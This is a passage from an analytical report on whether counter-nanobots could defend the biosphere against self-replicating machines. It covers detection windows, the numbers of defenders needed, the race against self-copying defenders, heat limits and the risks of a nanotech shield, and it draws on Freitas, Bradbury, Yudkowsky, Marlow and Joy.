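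Replicators would be harder to detect on the sea floor. At Freitas's threshold of 20,000 tons, there would be about 20 million replicators per square metre of seabed, roughly as many as the natural cells of similar size in the lowest millimetre of water above it. If the replicators drifted upwards, natural cells could outnumber them by many orders of magnitude.

Freitas's most ambitious proposal was to send microscopic monitors into living cells. He allowed each monitor 100 seconds to enter a cell and check it for intruders. A human body has about 10¹⁴ cells, counting bacteria, so 10¹¹ monitors could check them all every day. The monitors would take up about a tenth of a cubic centimetre in total.

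Organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants, animals and fungi, contain about 3 × 10²⁶ cells in total. Visiting each cell once a year would take about 10²¹ monitors with a total volume of 1,000 cubic metres. They would draw 10 gigawatts, which Freitas put at about 0.1 per cent of the power people were generating in 2000.

Even if monitors visited each cell only once a year, they would check hundreds of millions of cells in a large tree every second. Freitas calculated that they would find a milligram of replicators in a redwood in about a tenth of a second. But with a growth time of 100 seconds, a milligram could grow in 81 minutes to the largest mass that the biosphere's carbon allows. Even an alarm at the instant somebody released a single replicator would give only two hours and seven minutes of warning.

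The 10-gigawatt estimate also excludes bacteria, which Freitas assumed to number 5 × 10³⁰ and make up about half of the biomass. Inspecting them the same way would take nearly 17,000 times as many monitors and about 17 times the power that people were generating. Checking a bacterium might take much less than 100 seconds, but leaving bacteria out would give an attacker an obvious place to hide replicators.

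Finney thought this system would be "among the most sophisticated nanotech applications imaginable" and that replicators could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built it. Bradbury answered that surveillance could start by using existing technology to detect heat and gases, and become more complex as nanotechnology advanced. This early surveillance would work only if the first attackers built replicators that produced noticeable heat or gas.

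Yudkowsky argued that if monitors could detect replicators, replicators might also detect the monitors and hide. Bradbury replied that machines this small would usually have to touch to detect each other, so both would find out at the same time, and the monitor could then call for help. This is a fair answer for a replicator that a monitor bumps into, but a weaker one for a replicator designed to pass as something harmless.

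### Replicators that spread first and act later

An attacker could avoid most of these alarms by spreading the replicators before they did noticeable damage. In one such strategy, which Freitas called "Build/Destroy", the attacker distributes seed machines near their targets, where they multiply as stealthily as possible. When there are enough, they stop copying themselves and only destroy. The time left then depends on how many there are rather than how fast they multiply.

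Freitas used the example of a human body infested with machines that kill by drilling through a tenth of it, using only the fuel they carry. If there are half as many machines, each has to drill twice as far. Drag increases with speed, so they have to move at half the speed to make their fuel last, and killing the person takes four times as long. About 42 grams of machines would kill a person in one second, while a milligram would take about 60 years.

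Early detection is therefore much more valuable here than against exponential growth. Finding the machines when there are a hundredth as many gives the defenders 10,000 times as long. But the result assumes a crude attack, in which the machines drill through seven kilograms of tissue. Machines that cut a few vital nerves or released a poison would not have to do that.

In a lecture on the ethics of nanotechnology, Kurzweil (2006) said people could deal with ordinary grey goo because its front would advance slowly and they would see it coming. In his "nightmare scenario," replicators would first spread everywhere unnoticed, using only one in a thousand trillion of the biosphere's carbon atoms, and then all start copying themselves rapidly when something triggered them.

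Growing from one part in 10¹⁵ to the whole takes about 50 doublings, because 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. Kurzweil estimated that this would take about 90 minutes, or 108 seconds per doubling, somewhat slower than Freitas's minimal replicator. Waste heat would slow the last doublings, though it could also kill much of what the replicators had not yet consumed.

Replicators released at a single site would take days or weeks to reach distant regions. In Kurzweil's scenario, they spread before anyone raises the alarm, so the defenders cannot use that time. If sensors detected the replicators once they had converted one hundred-millionth of the carbon, they would need 27 more doublings, or 48 minutes, to convert the rest. If the largest acceptable loss were 1 per cent, the defenders would have 36 minutes. Aircraft could not carry counter-nanobots around the world in that time, so the defenders would need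 them in place already.

To get more warning, the defenders would have to find the seeds before the trigger, but all the seeds together would weigh only about a kilogram. Infrared satellites would not help, since dormant machines give off practically no heat. Even if the seeds had been multiplying with a growth time of a month, their heat output would have peaked at about 45 watts worldwide.

Sampling looks more promising, because seeds that are everywhere will turn up in any large enough sample. If each weighs as much as Freitas's minimal replicator, there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ of them, or 140 in an average kilogram of living matter. An inspector who could recognise a single replicator among the roughly hundred million cells in a gram of leaf would expect to find one after checking about seven grams, which is far less work than visiting every cell on Earth.

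The attacker could make the search harder by using fewer seeds. Spreading one per square metre of land, instead of about 4,600, would force the inspector to check an average of 33 kilograms of living matter to find one, but would add only 12 doublings, or 22 minutes, to the attack. The added time is short because the warning formula is logarithmic, which is also why better sensors would add little warning.

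Inspectors might also find defensive machines spread through the biosphere. Kurzweil pointed out that deploying a self-replicating immune system "looks just like the first stage" of the attack. Freitas wanted researchers to develop ways of telling friendly machines from hostile ones. Without a reliable method, an attacker could disguise the seeds as part of the defence.

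## How many defenders are needed if they do not copy themselves

Freitas argued that factory-made counter-nanobots could defeat replicators without copying themselves. If the defenders already have a large stock when the attack begins, their machines can destroy replicators faster than the survivors multiply, without any addition to the stock. The *Lifeboat Foundation NanoShield Proposal* (2006), which Freitas wrote with the futurist Michael Vassar, went further, arguing that a constant concentration of counter-nanobots could stop an exponentially growing population and that the response would not have to be instant.

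### Why a fixed stock might be enough

Freitas thought that, if both sides had equally good technology, the defenders would have three advantages while the replicators were still multiplying. The first is preparation, since the defenders can build overwhelming numbers of counter-nanobots and position them before an attack. The second is efficiency, because a counter-nanobot only has to attack, while a replicator has to copy itself and evade capture at the same time. The third is leverage, because wrecking a complex machine usually takes less time, energy and material than building one. Freitas gave the example of a small bomb destroying a large bomb factory. He thought only preparation would remain fully effective once the replicators stopped copying themselves and turned to destruction.

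Leverage can also help the attacker, because a counter-nanobot is a complex machine too, and a replicator that can take a leaf apart might be able to disable one.

Freitas expressed the balance as a condition on mass. A mass M_D of counter-nanobots can hold a mass M_R of replicators steady if

M_D ≥ (h/τ) M_R,

where h is the removal time, the average time one counter-nanobot needs to deal with one replicator and be ready for the next. If h is one second and τ is 100 seconds, a tonne of counter-nanobots can hold 100 tonnes of replicators. Freitas expected h to be much shorter than τ in most cases, so the defence could win with far less material than the attacker.

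Comparing total masses works only if the two kinds of machine weigh about the same. The counter-nanobots that Freitas designed for cleaning the air weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg each, nearly 1,200 times as much as his minimal replicator. Each would still deal with only one replicator at a time, so a tonne of them could hold only about 0.85 kg of minimal replicators.

*Microbivores* (Freitas, 2001) gives the most detailed estimate of a removal time. It presents a theoretical design for a machine that would hunt bacteria in the blood and would not copy itself. A microbivore would recognise and grip a bacterium in less than half a millisecond, swallow it in about a second and digest it in 24 seconds. The whole cycle would take about 26 seconds, which Freitas rounded up to 30. At that rate, each machine could keep only three replicators with a growth time of 100 seconds from increasing in number.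 A diamond-like replicator would be harder to break up than a bacterium, but a counter-nanobot might save time by jamming it or putting it in a bag instead of digesting it.

Replicators are easy to destroy once somebody has found them. Bradbury pointed out that diamond begins to burn at 870 to 1,070 kelvins, so a propane torch would be hot enough. He also suggested using carbon-rich bait to lure the machines between two electrodes and electrocute them. Finding them is harder. Freitas included search time in the removal time, but searching takes longer as replicators become rarer, so it needs a separate condition.

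### When replicators are plentiful

Suppose that there are so many replicators that a counter-nanobot finds a new one as soon as it has finished with the last. D counter-nanobots then remove D/h replicators per second, however many there are. N replicators produce rN new ones per second, where r is the growth rate, 1/τ. The population therefore changes at the rate

dN/dt = rN − D/h.

The replicator population, N, shrinks only if it is below D/(rh), where D is the number of counter-nanobots, r is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and h is the time a counter-nanobot takes to destroy one replicator. Above this saturation point, the replicators keep increasing even though every counter-nanobot is working as fast as it can.

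Small differences in the replicator population near the saturation point decide the outcome. If the population starts 1 per cent below that point, the counter-nanobots remove nearly all the replicators in 4.6 growth times, or under eight minutes when τ is 100 seconds. If it starts 1 per cent above, it reaches twice the saturation point in the same time and then grows almost as if there were no defenders. A fixed stock of counter-nanobots that arrives slightly late therefore fails completely unless more can be brought in.

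### When replicators are scarce

When replicators are rare, the counter-nanobots spend nearly all their time searching, and a shorter removal time makes little difference. Let c be the number of counter-nanobots per cubic metre and q the volume that each one searches per second. A replicator then gets caught at an average rate of cq per second, and the population shrinks if

cq > r.

The number of counter-nanobots needed does not depend on the number of replicators. Twice as many replicators produce twice as many copies, but the counter-nanobots also run into them twice as often.

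The concentration of defenders has to be high enough everywhere the replicators can live. If half of a forest has twice the necessary concentration and the other half has none, the average is high enough, but the replicators multiply freely in the unprotected half.

Both limits appear in experiments with neutrophils, white blood cells that engulf bacteria. According to *Towards modeling phage therapy*, bacteria in laboratory cultures decline only if the concentration of neutrophils exceeds a critical level, which does not depend on the number of bacteria. *Neutrophil-Mediated Phagocytosis of Staphylococcus aureus*, a review, reports a measured level of 300,000 to 400,000 neutrophils per millilitre. But when researchers injected increasing doses of bacteria into the thighs or lungs of mice, the infection grew out of control above a certain dose. *Towards modeling phage therapy* attributes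 this to saturation, since each neutrophil can kill only so many bacteria in a given time. The experiments support the form of the two conditions but give no values of h or q for machines.

Freitas's calculations for microbivores illustrate fighting in the search-limited range. A dose of 10¹² machines, about 12 cubic centimetres in volume, would clear a mild blood infection in about eight minutes if each machine captured every bacterium it touched. A severe infection, with a thousand times as many bacteria, would take only about two minutes longer. If a capture took ten collisions on average, the same dose would need one and a half to two hours. A tenth of the dose would fail, because the bacteria would multiply faster than the machines caught them.

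Replicators that double faster require more defenders. Freitas assumed that the bacteria doubled every 1,000 seconds. If replicators the size of bacteria doubled every 69 seconds instead, his formula gives a minimum of 2.3 × 10¹¹ microbivores for one person's blood, or 2.3 × 10¹² if each capture takes ten collisions. He calculated that 10¹² microbivores could give off 200 watts, close to the most heat a patient could tolerate. The smaller number would therefore be feasible, but the larger might produce enough heat to kill the patient.

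### Is a constant concentration enough?

The NanoShield claim is correct in the search-limited range, where a constant concentration of defenders can defeat exponential growth because removals rise in proportion to the number of replicators. It fails above the saturation point, where removals stop rising. It also depends on having enough defenders where the replicators are.

Protecting the whole biosphere would take a very large stock of defenders. Freitas's formula implies that a microbivore searches about 230 cubic micrometres of blood per second. Neither he nor Vassar applied this figure to the biosphere, but a rough estimate can be made by assuming that replicators in living matter are as easy to catch as bacteria in blood. If 88,000 tonnes of microbivores were spread evenly through 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of living matter, there would be about 1.4 per cubic millimetre. They would take an average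 of 35 days to find any given replicator, so they could control only replicators with a growth time longer than that.

Controlling replicators with a growth time of 100 seconds would take about 2.6 billion tonnes of defenders, or 0.05 per cent of the mass of the biosphere. If the growth time were a day, three million tonnes would be enough. These figures are probably too low, because they are based on searching blood, a moving liquid, and solid wood would be much harder to search. They also leave out soil, air and water. Sensors that could recognise a replicator without touching it could reduce the mass needed, perhaps greatly.

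Far fewer machines would be needed if they were concentrated where the replicators are. At the concentration needed for the fastest replicators, 88,000 tonnes of microbivores could fill the living matter on about 16,600 square kilometres of average land. That is the area of a circle with a radius of 73 kilometres, about as far as wind could carry replicators in two hours. This stock could therefore contain a release at one place if the defenders found it and delivered the machines within two hours, and if the replicators had not passed the saturation point. It could not contain simultaneous releases at a million sites.

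The claim that the response need not be instant is also easier to support for machines already in place, because stored machines must be deployed by a deadline.

### How long the defenders have

A stored stock has to arrive before the replicators pass the saturation point, N_s. If the defenders detect N_d replicators, the response time must satisfy

response time < τ ln(N_s / N_d), with N_s = Dτ/h.

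If the largest acceptable loss would occur before the saturation point, the deadline is the time of that loss. Counter-nanobots that meet the deadline arrive while they can still reduce the replicator population. To eliminate it, they must also meet the search condition once few replicators remain.

The table applies this inequality to a stock of 88,000 tonnes, the size of the fleet that Freitas proposed for cleaning the air, though he did not work out these cases himself. It assumes that h is one second, that both kinds of machine weigh the same, that the sensors detect the replicators when they total one tonne, and that the whole stock can reach them. The last column shows the window if the acceptable loss is only 1,000 tonnes of living matter, with each tonne becoming a tonne of replicators.

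| Growth time, τ | Saturation point | Window | Window with ten times the stock | Window if only 1,000 tonnes may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 8.8 million tonnes | 27 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | 88 million tonnes | 5.1 hours | 5.7 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 10,000 seconds | 880 million tonnes | 57 hours | 64 hours | 19 hours |

Slower replication helps the defenders in two ways: it delays each doubling and raises the saturation point. Replicators that take 100 times as long to grow therefore give the defenders nearly 130 times as long to respond, or 57 hours instead of 27 minutes. In that time, aircraft could carry counter-nanobots anywhere in the world, rather than only to places near a depot.

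Building more counter-nanobots adds little time. Against the fastest replicators, increasing the stock tenfold, to 880,000 tonnes, adds less than four minutes. Removal speed also matters little. If each removal took 30 seconds, as with a microbivore, the 27 minutes would shrink to 21.

The weight of the replicators matters more. With Freitas's minimal replicators and a stock of his air-cleaning machines, the saturation point for a growth time of 100 seconds would fall from 8.8 million tonnes to about 7,500 tonnes, and the window would shrink from 27 minutes to 15.

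It is also optimistic to assume that the whole stock can reach the replicators. Freitas imagined storing the fleet at a million sites about 23 kilometres apart, with 88 kg at each. If only the nearest site could respond in time, the saturation point would be 8.8 tonnes and the window would be three and a half minutes. The air-cleaning machines would fly at 0.1 metres a second, covering about 20 metres in that time. The defenders would need fast aircraft to carry them, many more sites, or sensors that detected the replicators long before there was a tonne of them.

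### A net around the planet

Freitas designed the fleet to clear the air of "gray dust", the solar-powered replicators that could go from barely detectable to blocking all sunlight in about three and a half hours. He described this defence in the most detail, so it is the best test of whether a fixed stock of defenders could work.

The fleet would consist of 4.4 × 10²² machines, each with a volume of one cubic micrometre. Each would carry a folded piece of net woven from carbon fibres one nanometre thick, with holes 460 nanometres across, just small enough to stop the smallest gray dust he considered likely. Unfolded, a piece would be about 110 micrometres square. Together, the pieces would cover the Earth and weigh 4,400 tonnes, out of 88,000 tonnes for the whole fleet. People at the million sites would launch the machines to just above the dust. The machines would then use solar power to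 pull the net down through the air, bagging the dust as they went.

One sweep would take about 24 hours. The dust has a growth time of about 2,750 seconds, so a day is about 31 growth times. If the same machines filtered air at random instead, they would take about 31 growth times on average to catch any given replicator, and the dust would multiply almost as fast as it would without them.

The net can do better because it advances as a front, leaving clean air above it. It doesn't matter if the replicators keep multiplying in the air below, as long as the net has room for everything it meets and lets nothing through.

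Finding room for the collected dust is a manageable problem. Once the dust blocks all the sunlight, it produces roughly the same amount again in every growth time. A sweep that started then might have to collect 32 times the original amount, or about half that if the dust stopped growing at night. Freitas calculated that a machine could fold its whole piece of net into a bag large enough for its share of 28 times the original amount. But a spherical bag covers only a quarter of the area of the sheet it is made from, so the machine could no longer cover its part of the sky. Carrying separate bags would solve this and only about double the amount of net.

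Leaks are harder to prevent. During a 24-hour sweep, the dust could multiply about 40 trillion times over if it had enough light, so repeated sweeps would reduce it only if each let through fewer than one replicator in 40 trillion. Freitas estimated that when the dust blocked 1 per cent of the sunlight, insects' breathing tubes would hold about one in a billion of the replicators. The average bird would contain about 40, and the average person's lungs about 10,000. If the net let the insects pass without cleaning them, the replicators inside them could restore the dust to its previous level in about 16 hours.

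Freitas saw the problem and called for quarantine or inspection of insects and birds, but there are at least 10¹⁸ insects. The weather could open further gaps, because rising air often moves much faster than 0.1 metres a second and would stretch and fold a net meant to descend evenly.

Freitas also suggested a faster system. It would use 10,000 times as much mesh and draw air through it at a hundredth of the speed, and so filter the whole atmosphere 100 times as fast for the same power. A complete pass would take about 15 minutes, or a third of a growth time. This system passes both tests, because it would catch replicators about three times as fast as they multiplied, even if it filtered air at random, and would have plenty of room for them. Starting from total darkness, it could remove the last replicator in roughly a day. A leak would also be less serious, because a replicator that left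 an insect's body would soon reach the filter.

The mesh alone would weigh 44 million tonnes, while the dust would weigh about 370 million tonnes when it blocked all sunlight. Freitas calculated that the original fleet would block less than 0.5 per cent of sunlight, but 10,000 times as much mesh in the sky might block most of it. Filters on the ground would avoid blocking the light, but they would have to draw in air from every height.

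### Hiding and disguise

Yudkowsky, who warned that replicators might hide from monitors, also objected that Freitas's battle plans were not "twisted enough" for a real arms race. He argued that military replicators would not wait for a net to sweep them up. He compared Freitas's analysis to studying a computer's transistors, finding that the machine rejects almost every incorrect password, and concluding that the internet is secure. People cannot reliably protect their own computers even though they can inspect and change every byte of memory, so Yudkowsky doubted that they would do better in the physical world, where they control much less.

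Hiding reduces q in the search condition. If a replicator's disguise worked against 999 out of 1,000 counter-nanobots, it would take a thousand times as many to catch the replicator at the same rate as without the disguise.

Bradbury replied that replicators busy avoiding the nets would reproduce more slowly, and that the nets could herd those that escaped capture into an area where they would run out of food. He thought the outcome would depend on numbers, as it does with bacteria. A cubic centimetre of streptococcus injected into a person would be very dangerous, but the immune system would probably kill a single bacterium before it multiplied much. Bradbury also argued that people tolerate poor computer security because failures seldom kill anyone, and that they would demand much better protection if failures were deadly.

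Bradbury was right that evasion has drawbacks for replicators. A disguise that makes them ten times as hard to find gains them nothing if it also makes them grow ten times as slowly. But a disguise might barely slow their growth. For example, a replicator with the outer surface of a common bacterium could fool a counter-nanobot that identified things by touch, and the replicator would not have to flee. The reply about computers explains why people have spent too little on security, but it does not show that spending more would work. Yudkowsky's comparison does not prove that a defence would fail either, but it undermines any estimate of q that treats replicators as passive targets.

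An attacker could also release harmless decoys to waste the counter-nanobots' time. A microbivore would need only about 0.13 milliseconds to identify an object and let it go, so the attacker would need nearly 8,000 decoys for every replicator to add a second to the removal time. Decoys that required closer inspection would work much better.

A replicator disguised as a counter-nanobot would be more dangerous still. Henri Kluytmans (2000), in a mailing-list discussion titled *A perfect nanodefence*, argued that a defence does not have to be perfect, but would need more resources in reserve than the attacker and a way to tell whether the attacker had secretly modified any of the defender's machines. The second requirement is harder to meet, because an attacker who can copy the signal that identifies the defender's machines can make them ignore the replicators or attack one another.

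The novelist John Robert Marlow proposed a partial solution. Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, pointed out that replicators might destroy nearby sentries before they could raise the alarm. He suggested that every defensive machine should continually transmit a signal that all was well, so that silence or jamming would trigger a counterattack. Scouts would also have to report in person at changing times and places. These measures would make it harder to destroy the sentries unnoticed, but Marlow acknowledged that forged signals would remain a problem and that encryption would have to deal with them. (His swarm would also copy itself, but sentries that did not could use the same signals.)

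### What happens when one gets through

In the same mailing-list discussion, the contributor Zero Powers objected that a shield would have to stop every attacker, since a single replicator could soon become billions. Billy Brown replied that this applied only to a hollow shield, the kind Bostrom had already warned against. If the counter-nanobots were everywhere, an intruder would risk detection each time a defender came near, and Brown expected that to happen many times a second. He also guessed that a fight between two nanobots would take milliseconds while copying took tens of seconds, so the intruder could not build reinforcements in time.

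Brown's encounter rate of ten microbivores a second is too high, since by Freitas's formula the microbivores would have to fill about half the available space. But his argument also works at a much lower rate. With a growth time of 100 seconds, the defence needs slightly more than one successful encounter per replicator every 100 seconds. At ten times that rate, a replicator would have about one chance in a thousand of surviving long enough to complete a copy. A leak is therefore survivable wherever the search condition holds comfortably, but disastrous when the defence is a single front with nothing behind it, like the 24-hour net.

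Counter-nanobots that fill the interior of whatever they protect have to fight inside it. Zero Powers did not find the idea of a battle in his brain reassuring, and Brown, one of the more confident defenders of the shield, agreed that this was "the big problem with personal defenses". Brown described five possible outcomes, ranging from one in which not even hardware could survive an attack to one in which people could easily immunise everybody. He thought the middle one most likely. In that outcome, a person could survive only a tiny dose of hostile machines, and people would rely on pressure suits, airtight habitats and careful decontamination. He thought attackers could easily destroy the natural biosphere even in the next better outcome, in which anyone with money could buy protection.

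### Emergency measures

If the replicators pass the saturation point, the defenders need a way to destroy large numbers of them at once. Brown expected a dense swarm to be easy to see, so large weapons could destroy nearly all of it and leave only "a few ragged survivors" for the counter-nanobots. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, compared this kind of layered response to firefighting, where a household extinguisher is used for a fire in a pan, the fire brigade for a burning building, and bulldozers and air tankers for a forest fire.

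The NanoShield proposal had similar layers. Distributed sensors and counter-nanobots would deal with ordinary outbreaks, and the emergency measures behind them included heating the affected area, laser platforms in orbit, and curtains of "utility fog", a hypothetical material made of tiny robots that link arms to form a solid. When the Lifeboat Foundation began raising money for the NanoShield in 2008, its spokesperson said it would not fund the curtains or the lasers in the near future.

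An emergency strike alone delays the replicators only briefly. Destroying 99.9 per cent of them sets them back by 6.9 growth times, which is less than 12 minutes if the growth time τ is 100 seconds and 19 hours if it is 10,000 seconds. The strike can still decide the outcome if it brings the population below the saturation point while enough counter-nanobots are in place. Marlow warned that the blast wave from a nuclear explosion might carry surviving replicators away to start new outbreaks.

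These measures would also destroy some of what they were meant to save. Wood can catch fire at about 500 kelvins, hundreds of degrees below the temperature at which diamond burns, so a laser hot enough to burn the replicators would burn the forest first. Gentler heating might be enough if diamond-building machines make too many errors even at room temperature, a possibility Freitas wanted the Lifeboat Foundation to investigate. Even gentler heating would kill many plants and animals. A curtain would do less harm, but it would have to close before the wind carried replicators past it.

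The permanent part of the shield also has side effects. The Lifeboat Foundation itself warned that the owners of a NanoShield might use it to oppress people, and that a software bug or a hacker might turn it into a weapon. Bill Joy told Freitas that such a shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Freitas answered that blocking the development of defences would leave the world with nothing to stop an attack. His answer is a good reason to develop and store counter-nanobots, but a weaker reason to release them in advance. Against the fastest replicators, meeting the search condition everywhere could mean putting billions of tonnes of machines into living things, and anyone who took control of those machines could attack without building replicators.

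## Whether defenders that copy themselves could catch up

If counter-nanobots could copy themselves, people would not have to keep billions of tonnes of them in living things. A small stock could multiply when an attack began and stop when there were enough. But they would usually start late and have to overtake a population that was already doubling.

### The cost of starting late

Suppose that an attacker releases one replicator and the defenders release one self-copying counter-nanobot a time L later. The replicators have a growth time of τ and the counter-nanobots have a growth time of τ_d. At a time t after the attacker's release, there are e^(t/τ) replicators and e^((t − L)/τ_d) counter-nanobots. These numbers are equal when

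t = Lτ / (τ − τ_d).

If the defenders start an hour late and their machines copy themselves twice as fast as the attacker's, they catch up two hours after the attacker's release. If their machines' growth time is only 10 per cent shorter, they catch up ten hours after the release. If their machines copy no faster than the attacker's, they never catch up.

Freitas's minimal replicators could convert the biosphere in about two hours and seven minutes if nothing slowed them, long before the slightly faster defenders caught up. Defenders that copied themselves twice as fast as the replicators would catch up just in time, but by then each side would weigh about 32 billion tonnes.

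Defenders can draw level before full conversion, which takes 76 of the replicators' growth times, only if their delay L is less than 76(τ − τ_d), where τ is the replicators' growth time and τ_d is the defenders'. If the replicators' growth time is 100 seconds, defenders twice as fast could start up to 63 minutes late, and defenders with a 10 per cent shorter growth time could start almost 13 minutes late. If it is a day, the limits would be 38 days and just over a week.

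A larger starting stock makes up for lost time. Starting with x counter-nanobots for every replicator released is equivalent to a head start of τ_d ln x. If both kinds of machine weigh the same and have a growth time of 100 seconds, a tonne of counter-nanobots would make up for a delay of 80 minutes against a single replicator, but less than 12 minutes against a kilogram of replicators.

It is hard to see why the defenders' machines would copy faster than the replicators in the wild. They would have to gather food there too, and also carry equipment for recognising and disabling their targets. In *Major Technologies*, a mailing-list discussion from January 1999, Anders Sandberg argued that replicators with enough computing power to plan would copy too slowly to be much of a threat. Counter-nanobots that had to distinguish enemy machines from friendly ones would be slowed in the same way.

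### Removing replicators while copying

Counter-nanobots can stop the replicators from increasing even while outnumbered, because each one can remove many replicators. If the removal time h is one second and the replicators' growth time is 100 seconds, one counter-nanobot per 100 replicators is enough.

The following calculation is this report's own. It adds copying to the earlier equation for a fixed stock and assumes that replicators are so plentiful that no counter-nanobot has to search for one. It also assumes that the machines mix evenly, that counter-nanobots copy at full speed while they remove replicators, that replicators never destroy them, and that neither side runs short of material or overheats. With N replicators growing at rate r and D counter-nanobots growing at rate s,

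dN/dt = rN − D/h and dD/dt = sD.

Let ρ be the number of counter-nanobots per replicator, D/N. Its proportional growth rate is the growth rate of D minus that of N, so

dρ/dt = ρ(s − r + ρ/h).

The ratio rises only if

ρ > h(r − s).

When the counter-nanobots copy more slowly than the replicators (s < r), they need a minimum ratio of defenders to replicators at deployment to catch up. Above that minimum, they gain ground at an increasing pace because each defender has fewer replicators left to remove. Below it, they fall further behind even though their numbers keep growing. Copying half as fast as the replicators lowers the minimum from one defender per 100 replicators to one per 200.

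At equal speeds (s = r), the minimum is zero. Even a tiny number of counter-nanobots would eventually win if the biosphere lasted long enough. The equation becomes dρ/dt = ρ²/h, which means that the number of replicators per counter-nanobot, 1/ρ, falls by 1/h every second. The replicators stop increasing when that number reaches τ/h. If the defenders have k growth times left in which to bring this about, the number at the start can be at most (k + 1)τ/h, so the starting ratio must be at least

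ρ₀ = rh / (k + 1).

With h at one second, τ at 100 seconds and k at 20, the defenders need one counter-nanobot per 2,100 replicators. A stock that could not copy itself would have to be 21 times as large. But the smaller stock would allow much more damage, because one tonne of replicators would grow to 23 million tonnes before they stopped increasing.

When the counter-nanobots copy faster than the replicators (s > r), the ratio of counter-nanobots to replicators rises from any starting point. If they copy much faster, their starting number hardly matters. With 20 growth times left, counter-nanobots that copied twice as fast could start with one machine per 97 billion replicators.

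### Copying takes time away from fighting

The assumption that a machine can copy itself and fight at the same time, both at full speed, is optimistic. Defenders that copy themselves would lose the efficiency that Freitas expected from machines that only attack.

Suppose that a counter-nanobot spends a fraction f of its time copying and the rest removing replicators. The proportional growth rate of the ratio becomes

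fs + (1 − f)ρ/h − r.

The defenders do best by spending all their time on whichever activity contributes more, so the growth rate cannot exceed the larger of s and ρ/h, minus r. If the counter-nanobots copy no faster than the replicators, the ratio can rise only when ρ is greater than rh. The same condition applies to a fixed stock, so copying gives the defenders no advantage in this case. Dividing the work between machines that only build and machines that only fight gives the same result.

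The table shows the highest ratio of replicators to counter-nanobots at deployment that would still let the defenders stop the increase in time. It assumes that h is one second and the replicators' growth time is 100 seconds, so 20 growth times are about 33 minutes.

| Counter-nanobots' growth time | Copying and fighting at once, 20 growth times left | Copying and fighting at once, 5 growth times left | Copying or fighting, 20 growth times left |
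|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot copy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 seconds | 200 | 190 | 100 |
| 100 seconds | 2,100 | 600 | 100 |
| 90 seconds | 8,300 | 840 | 920 |
| 50 seconds | 97 billion | 30,000 | 49 billion |

Defenders that copy themselves much faster than the replicators can therefore win even if they start in very small numbers. For other defenders, a larger starting number helps more than the ability to copy.

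### What the defenders would be made of

The equations also assume unlimited raw material. In the wild, both sides would draw on the same supply, which is what the defenders are meant to protect, so a counter-nanobot that turns a leaf into copies of itself would destroy the leaf just as a replicator would.

Marlow regarded competition for material as an advantage. He proposed a self-copying "superswarm" that would already be everywhere when an attack began. It would build new members from dismantled replicators and from nearby material the replicators would otherwise use, depriving them of what they needed to multiply. He recognized that the swarm would need strict priorities about what to take apart, because without them it would cause the destruction the attacker intended.

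Wrecked replicators could supply much of what the defenders needed. On Freitas's figures, burning a kilogram of diamond releases about 33 MJ, while building a kilogram of machines wastes about 100 MJ. A counter-nanobot would need roughly four times its own weight in wreckage for each copy, three parts for fuel and one for building material. If it dismantled one replicator of its own weight every second, it would have enough in four seconds. If each took 30 seconds, as with a microbivore, it would collect only 3.3 times its weight in 100 seconds and would have to copy more slowly or consume something else. As the defenders began to win, wreckage would also run out when they needed more machines to search for the remaining replicators.

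### Heat from both sides

In their NanoShield proposal, Freitas and Vassar rejected self-copying defenders partly because, they argued, waste heat from both sides multiplying would overheat the biosphere. A defence that does not copy itself avoids most of this problem. Freitas expected that disabling a replicator would use far less energy than the replicator would need to make one copy, so each removal would prevent more heat than it caused.

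In the race where the defenders draw level after two hours, the two sides would by then have built about 63 billion tonnes of machines and released 6 × 10²¹ joules of heat, most of it in the last few minutes. If that heat stayed in living matter, it would be about four times the amount needed to bring all living matter to the boil.

Defenders that removed replicators quickly might add much less heat. If there were one counter-nanobot per 100 replicators, and both kinds of machine had the same weight and growth time, the counter-nanobots would increase the total heat by only about 1 per cent. But counter-nanobots may be much heavier. If each weighed nearly 1,200 times as much as a replicator, like the air-cleaning machines Freitas designed, then at the same ratio they would have about 12 times the replicators' total mass and produce about 12 times as much heat.

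Finding the last replicators could also require a lot of copying. Controlling the fastest ones throughout all living matter would take roughly 2.6 billion tonnes of microbivores. A stock of 88,000 tonnes with a growth time of 100 seconds could reach that size in 17 minutes. This speed is the strongest reason to use self-copying defenders. But building the extra machines at 100 MJ per kilogram would release enough heat to warm all living matter by about 16 °C, which few mammals would survive. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the rise would be less than 2 °C.

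The defenders could copy more slowly to let the heat escape. But a planet at 300 kelvins would need at least 83 minutes to shed that heat, and a kilogram of the fastest replicators could destroy the biosphere in 58 minutes if nothing slowed them. Heat would slow the replicators too, but an attacker who wanted to destroy the biosphere would have no reason to keep it cool. The claim that both sides together would overheat the biosphere is right for fast, wasteful machines, but much weaker for efficient ones or for a local outbreak.

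### Whether the shield would be too dangerous

A self-copying defence might be dangerous even if it could win. Bill Joy, in Wired (2000), objected that nothing could stop Drexler's active shield from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". He compared it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, and quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke's view that a national shield that let no missiles through was nonsense. Joy thought shields against nanotechnology could not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research instead, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

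Freitas answered that a ban would fail and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise build defences. Joy later moved some way towards this position. Freitas quotes him arguing in 2003 that people should do all they could to "give the good guys a head start". But the need for some defence doesn't by itself justify one that copies itself, and Joy's objection is strongest against self-copying defences.

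A self-copying machine passes its faults on to its copies, while a fault in a machine that cannot copy itself stays in that machine, or at worst in everything the factory made to the same design. The 2.6 billion tonnes of microbivores would be about 2 × 10²⁶ machines. If one copy in 10²⁰ lost the instruction to stop multiplying but still worked, about two million machines would multiply out of control. Engineers might make such errors much rarer by adding checks that disable a machine if its digital instructions change. Those checks would not help if the original design was wrong, or if an attacker had learned to give the machines orders.

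Self-copying machines would also be more useful to an attacker who captured them. Taking over a few self-copying counter-nanobots would give the attacker replicators already able to survive in the environment and destroy the rest of the defence, while taking over a depot of non-copying machines would yield only the depot's contents.

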